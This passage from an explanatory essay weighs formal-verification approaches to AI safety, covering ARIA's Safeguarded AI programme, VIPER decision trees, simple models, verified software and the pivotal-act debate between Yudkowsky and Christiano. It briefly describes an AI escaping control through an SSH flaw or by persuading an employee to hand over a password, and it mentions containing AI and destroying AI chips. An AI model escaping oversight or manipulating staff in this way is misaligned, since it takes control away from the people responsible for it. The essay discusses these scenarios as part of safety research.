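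Critics also expected AI to help with proofs long before it could help much with modelling, where decades of expert work have fallen short. Defenders hope that AI assistants will draft models and look for counterexamples while people audit the results. AI has since become far better at proofs, as its work on Fermat's Last Theorem shows, but both sides expected this, so it doesn't settle the argument. Checking a proof doesn't show whether the model it relies on, such as a model of a cell, is accurate.

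Finally, a proof about a machine is useful only if it describes the machine actually being used. A buyer can check every step of a proof about a DNA synthesiser without knowing whether the manufacturer built it to the design in the proof. The problem is worse for an AI model used over the internet. Critics conclude that such proofs would require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Defenders propose cryptographic methods and tamper-resistant hardware to show that a proof applies to a particular system. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems and says existing methods need further work.

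The remaining dispute is mostly about scope. Defenders recommend the framework for power grids, supply chains and secure software, and argue that protecting these would leave society less exposed to dangerous AI. One critic, who attended the workshop where the framework paper was drafted, complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss whether the framework is feasible, but about powerful general AI when they discuss why it matters. This complaint is fair, because verifying a power grid makes one possible target harder for a general AI to attack but doesn't make the AI itself safe. The same critic says that a runtime monitor would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This is less fair, because the guarantee depends on the world model, which the monitor checks.

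*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities, takes a position between the two sides. Dawn Song, Lan Xue, Luke Ong and colleagues drafted it, and more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed it at a conference in April 2025. It concludes that current methods can't give strong assurances about how frontier AI systems will behave, but that further work may lead to sound and practical ones. It also describes more limited uses, such as proving that AI-written code or the measures that contain an AI meet precise specifications. Some of the framework's proponents worked on the statement. Co-authors Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark helped draft it, and Dalrymple contributed to it.

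### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA published its first thesis for Safeguarded AI in early 2024. It wanted to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that checks each output against a specification and a world model. The plan included £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed.

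ARIA dropped that part in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to produce, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the money to the modelling language and its tools.

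Hope for gatekeepers also faded. The original plan was to offer a safer way to use powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, this plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which proved wrong. Ammann's thesis says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient. ARIA also cancelled the planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

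The first-round projects on physical systems could continue to their planned end, but their reported results are modest. SAILS, a team working on medicine supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, modelled the industry's processes mathematically and identified promising uses for AI. It is now working with companies to build and test systems. This is useful groundwork, but ARIA doesn't report any supply chain running under a proved limit on risk.

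The project closest to the battery example is SAGEflex, at the University of Oxford, which aims to use AI agents that learn by trial and error to coordinate many small devices at the edges of the power grid. University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* says a lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting such methods. Power Systems Architecture Lab's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists a graded set of test problems among the project's objectives, but gives no results yet. Other teams have worked on drug manufacturing with AstraZeneca and on clinical trial design with Lindus Health.

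Cybersecurity suits the framework better because much of the world model already exists. People designed the processor and wrote down what each of its instructions does, whereas nobody has a comparable description of a cell or a crowd. HACMS, an earlier American research programme, showed that verified software, including software on a helicopter, could withstand sustained attacks by experts, but the proofs took a lot of skilled work. ARIA suggests a verified firewall as a first demonstration. It would protect the connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control, many of which once ran over dedicated wires and now use the internet.

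AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. This supports Dalrymple's prediction that commercial models would acquire the necessary abilities without ARIA's funding. It doesn't overturn the judgement of *The Singapore Consensus*, because the proofs cover the libraries, not Claude's behaviour.

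ARIA now funds teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under explicit assumptions about what an attacker can do. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will try to break each verified system. By early December 2026, ARIA had not announced the winners of its first call for these projects. The attacks will test the world model as much as the code. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs had left out.

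## When a restricted system is enough for the task

A class of restricted systems is *sufficient* for a task if its best system reaches the threshold the task requires, even if some unrestricted system would do better. For example, ARIA's verified firewall will have to stop attacks and let ordinary traffic through quickly enough, but it won't have to be the best firewall anyone could write.

Suppose a company needs its delivery robot to make 90 deliveries a day. The best unrestricted controller makes 99, and the best controller that the company can prove safe makes 95. The provably safe controller makes four fewer deliveries a day, but it is sufficient for the task. If the company needed 97 deliveries, no provably safe controller would be sufficient, although the performance loss would be the same.

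For a restriction to make the robot safer in practice, four conditions have to hold:

1. The restricted class contains a controller that does the job well enough.
2. Training or search can find that controller.
3. The property that the company proves covers the harm that people fear.
4. People use the restricted controller even though an unrestricted one is available.

Any of these conditions can fail while the other three hold. For example, if the provable controllers have no memory, a robot that finds a building's front door locked may go round to the side, forget that the front door was locked, and go back to try it again. The best such controller may be easy to train, provably free of collisions and liked by the company's safety officers, but make only 70 deliveries. Doyle and Patil similarly complained that restricted languages could not express what users needed.

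In another case, a provable controller that makes 95 deliveries exists, but training always settles on one that makes 80. Training might also find the right controller, but the company proves that it never exceeds walking pace, while the neighbours fear that it will roll into the road. Even if training finds the right controller and the proof covers the right property, the company may buy the unrestricted controller because it makes four more deliveries.

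### Trees that imitate neural networks

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that is a good test of whether adequate restricted systems exist and whether training can find them. VIPER produces *decision trees*, which choose an action by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is more than three units from the wall. Each question in a basic tree compares one number with a fixed limit, so the situations that lead to the same answers form a simple box. A solver can check these boxes much more easily than a neural network.

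VIPER works as follows:

1. Train a neural network to do the task well.
2. Let the network play, and record what it does in each situation.
3. Train a tree on the records, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would be costly.
4. Let the tree play, add what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached, and train a new tree on all the records.
5. Repeat step 4 many times and keep the best tree.

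The tree has to play because its small mistakes lead to situations the network would never have reached. The weight of a situation is the difference between the score the network predicts there and the score it predicts after the worst available action. In Pong, the weight is close to zero when the ball is far away and no single move matters, and about one when the ball is about to pass the paddle and the wrong move loses a point. These weights let the tree use its limited number of questions on situations where the choice of action matters.

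In Pong, a tree with 769 nodes (questions and answers) won every point in its test games, as the network did. Without the weights, a tree needed 7,967 nodes to do as well. On the harder task of making a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" run, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, about 4 per cent less than the network's 4,189. That loss would be acceptable for many purposes, but Bastani and colleagues report no proof about that tree.

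In their experiment with *cart-pole*, a controller keeps a pole upright by pushing the cart it stands on. A tree with a single question got the maximum score of 200, but good trees can be hard to find. An older method that trains a tree by trial and error, without a network to imitate, had reached only 104 after 200,000 practice runs. Bastani and colleagues built on an earlier finding that neural networks often do better than simpler models because they are easier to train, not because they can represent better solutions. Where that is true, developers can train an unrestricted network, train a simpler model to imitate it, and then discard the network.

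### What VIPER's proofs covered

For a toy version of Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent, VIPER produced a decision tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in 50 test games, but a solver found a way for it to lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss. The original network did not make this mistake, so the restriction had introduced a fault. However, Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network had other faults. Because they were using a tree, they could find its fault and repair it.

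With one question added at the top of the tree, the solver proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses. The proof uses an inductive invariant, as the Paxos proof does. A ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, so the same argument applies again. Lengthening the paddle slightly also removed the fault.

For the larger tree, Bastani and colleagues could prove only that small changes to the input would not change its action in five randomly chosen situations. They could not prove that it never loses, because they had no mathematical description of the real Pong game. Each proof took under three seconds. For a neural network in the same situations, a leading verifier of the time took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth. Verifiers for neural networks have improved a great deal since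 2018, so the difference is probably smaller now.

For cart-pole, the solver proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps under a simplified version of the physics. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove that a controller would bring the pole to rest, but neither the tree nor the network had this property. The training score did not measure it, since a perfect score required only that the pole not fall too far. The researchers therefore trained another tree to imitate a conventional controller designed for stability, and proved that the new tree brings the pole to rest if it starts very close to upright.

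*MAVIPER* (2022) later extended the method to train trees for several agents that act at once. But the trees can become very large. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can trace the rules behind a decision in a deep VIPER tree but cannot realistically work through the whole calculation themselves. Recent methods for playing games from the screen also often rely on a neural network to turn each picture into a list of objects. A proof about the tree does not cover that network, so the tree may respond correctly to an object that the network listed by mistake.

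VIPER is therefore good evidence that a decision tree can suffice for simple control tasks whose inputs are a few meaningful numbers. It is much weaker evidence that one can suffice for robots that work from camera images. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris et al., 2026) surveys more recent methods and still finds obstacles to using them to make realistic robots safer.

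### When many models are almost equally good

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), by Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, gives a more general reason to expect that simple systems will often suffice. Rudin argues that many different models often predict almost equally well on the same dataset, and that if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple.

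Suppose one model in a thousand is simple, and simple models are no rarer among good models than among the rest. If 10,000 models are almost as good as the best, we should expect about ten of them to be simple. If only 50 are almost as good, the chance that any of them is simple is about 5 per cent.

Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. She and her colleagues found a rule that was about as accurate on data from Florida, where both were wrong about a third of the time. The rule predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

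That high error rate helps explain why the simple rule does so well. Whether someone is arrested again depends on many events that no questionnaire records, so even the best model can't predict it accurately, and a simple one is only slightly less accurate. Rudin and her colleagues later argued that noise of this kind is one reason simple models do well on many real datasets.

The argument is much weaker for tasks where very accurate models exist. A good image classifier can label almost every photograph correctly, and nobody has found a short list of rules about individual pixels that comes close. The argument assumes that simple models are as common among the good ones as elsewhere, which is false if all the good classifiers are complicated, however many there are.

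Rudin recommends looking for a simple model before settling for a complicated one. This is sensible advice whether or not the argument holds in a particular case, because the search may succeed. A failed search doesn't show that no adequate simple model exists, since the developers may have missed it, as the cart-pole results illustrate. Even a three-line rule can be unfair or dangerous, though its simplicity makes such problems easier to notice.

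### Whether the proof covers the harm

AI has made proofs easier to produce, so more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code at Anthropic. He used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 describe, in formal languages (mainly Lean), a software kit for building agents. This led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, call the result good news but add that it doesn't establish that the code is correct. Someone has to choose the right specification, model and assumptions to establish that, and they consider this choice the new bottleneck.

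*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* similarly warns that a system can remain full of holes after one of its modules is verified, but it also gives an example of a module worth verifying. A researcher who works on controlling untrusted AI said that his plan for surviving depended heavily on SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote computer securely, and asked whether someone could make sure it wasn't broken. Proving that SSH has no flaw through which an AI could escape would address part of the harm he feared, though the AI might still escape by persuading an employee to give it a password.

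In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubts, as other critics do, whether world models match reality. Instead of building them, he wants people to ask directly what they are worried about and why it would or wouldn't happen. But developers who want a useful proof have to ask the same questions, because the answers determine what belongs in the specification. His objection is strongest against projects that choose a specification because it is easy to prove.

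### Why people might not use it

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing library with about a million users that looks for inputs that make a program break a stated rule. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't think such software can replace general AI, because it will not outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He says people should use verified software where it does outperform machine learning. They will use machine learning for the remaining tasks, and somebody will still have to deal with the risks.

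One reply is that verified software only has to be good enough for the task, not better than machine learning. This argument works when the buyer has a fixed need, but less well in a competitive market, where a rival's better product can raise the threshold. If customers get used to a company that makes 99 deliveries, 95 may no longer be enough.

How much competition matters also depends on who pays for accidents. Suppose each delivery earns the robot company £3, so the unrestricted controller brings in an extra £12 a day. Suppose too that a crash costs £100,000 and the restricted controller never crashes. If the company pays the full cost, the unrestricted controller is more profitable only if it crashes less than once in about 23 years. If injured pedestrians bear nine tenths of the cost, it is more profitable if it crashes less than once in a little over two years. The company would then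 profit from a robot that crashed every three years, even though the crashes cost society far more than the extra deliveries earn. A law that made the company pay in full would remove this incentive without requiring any particular design.

Proofs can also make a product better in ways that buyers notice. According to a commentary in Defense One (2025), Amazon Web Services uses mathematical reasoning about its software to improve security, deploy changes faster, make fewer errors and get more reliable performance. Proofs also made Necula and Lee's packet filters faster. In such cases, using proofs may not reduce performance, so it may not put a company at a competitive disadvantage.

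Verification is also becoming easier. Miyazono (2025) argues in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following* that verification is rare partly because few people know how to do it, and that AI could make up for the shortage. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of provable safety reported that experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and predicted that this would lead to a surge of safety applications. AI has since exceeded that level, and Anthropic's proofs about open-source libraries suggest that the applications are beginning to appear.

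However, AI makes unverified software cheaper too. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis*, agents now produce more code in an hour than a human team once did in months, and verification has fallen behind. A company that waits for a proof may still be slower than one that doesn't.

Making proofs easier to produce also does not answer Hatfield-Dodds's main point, which is that nobody knows how to write a conventional program that translates novels or recognises speech as well as a neural network does. He also considers tool AI unstable, because a simple loop turns it into an agent. The best reply is to verify the software around the network, as Cedar and CaMeL do. This keeps most of the network's abilities, but the guarantee covers only the actions that the software controls.

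Some users accept severe restrictions because they have unusually strong security needs. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes buildings for running AI models. The buildings have only the necessary features, and formal methods are applied to their most critical components. The software is fixed, connections to the outside are limited, and few people may enter. RAND accepts that these limits make the design unsuitable for general use, but recommends it for national security, emergency response and trials. Such users can make a restricted system worth building, but everyone else can still use an unrestricted one.

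### Can a weak AI prevent others from building a dangerous one?

A safe AI may not protect anybody from dangerous AIs that other people build unless it helps to stop or withstand them. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that no AI weak enough to be safe can do this. He compares proposals for weak systems to a sponge, which is safe but doesn't prevent another company from destroying the world six months later.

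Yudkowsky argues that knowledge and computing power spread. He expects five other developers to have an AI that could destroy the world within two years of the first, and thinks an agreement among the most powerful developers would only delay this. He concludes that while few developers have such an AI, one of them must carry out a *pivotal act*, an action that prevents everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is destroying all specialised AI chips. He doesn't recommend this, but thinks it only mildly overestimates the power the developer would need.

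He then argues that no weak AI could perform such an act. The other developers don't want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. If those people can't solve the problem themselves, they need an AI that can do things they couldn't have worked out. Any AI with that much power is dangerous unless its designers have successfully given it safe goals. The designers couldn't make it safe by trial and error either, because nobody can run a thousand failed attempts at destroying all the world's chips.

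Yudkowsky says he would accept an AI that performed a pivotal act with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing a billion people, so he isn't asking for a mathematical proof. He objects that restricted systems aren't enough for the one task he thinks matters. This objection applies especially to methods like MONA, which gives up plans that the overseer can't understand.

Some critics reply that an AI could be far better than people at one task and no better at others. A system that could design microscopic machines but was only ordinary at hacking and persuasion might be powerful enough to help and still be easy to contain. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that such narrow systems are possible for some scientific problems. Yudkowsky expects that an AI able to solve the hardest problems would have learned general methods that also work for dangerous tasks. He compares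 building a narrow system for such problems to building one that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Today's most capable models are some evidence for his view, since the same model can write proofs, find security flaws and give medical advice.

An AI that is restricted to outputting proofs doesn't have to be weak, since people can rely on a checked proof however capable the system that found it. Yudkowsky's argument that weak systems can't help therefore doesn't apply directly to such a system. But its users still need to find a theorem whose proof would help prevent a disaster. A proof that a power grid's software is secure would be useful, but it wouldn't stop anyone from training a dangerous AI.

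Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, rejects the search for a single decisive act. In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that AI systems with safe goals could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, none of which has to be sufficient alone. For example, they could advance safety research, demonstrate the risks convincingly, and take up opportunities that a dangerous AI would otherwise use to gain power quickly.

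This seems the most important objection, because Yudkowsky's argument sets an unusually high threshold. A weak AI would have to perform a pivotal act, something that people can't do now and that would settle the matter permanently. In practice, much of what AI contributes is work that people could have done themselves but that would have taken too long. Experts could have verified dozens of software libraries by hand, for example, but they would have needed years. If many such improvements make an attack harder, or give governments more time and better evidence, restricted systems can be worth having even though none of them performs a pivotal act.

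Yudkowsky would answer that delay helps only if people use the time to learn how to make powerful AI safe, and that defences which stop today's attackers may not stop a much more intelligent one. Both points are reasonable, so whether restricted systems are enough depends partly on how soon dangerous AI arrives and how far it outmatches existing defences. A proof about the restricted systems can't establish either.
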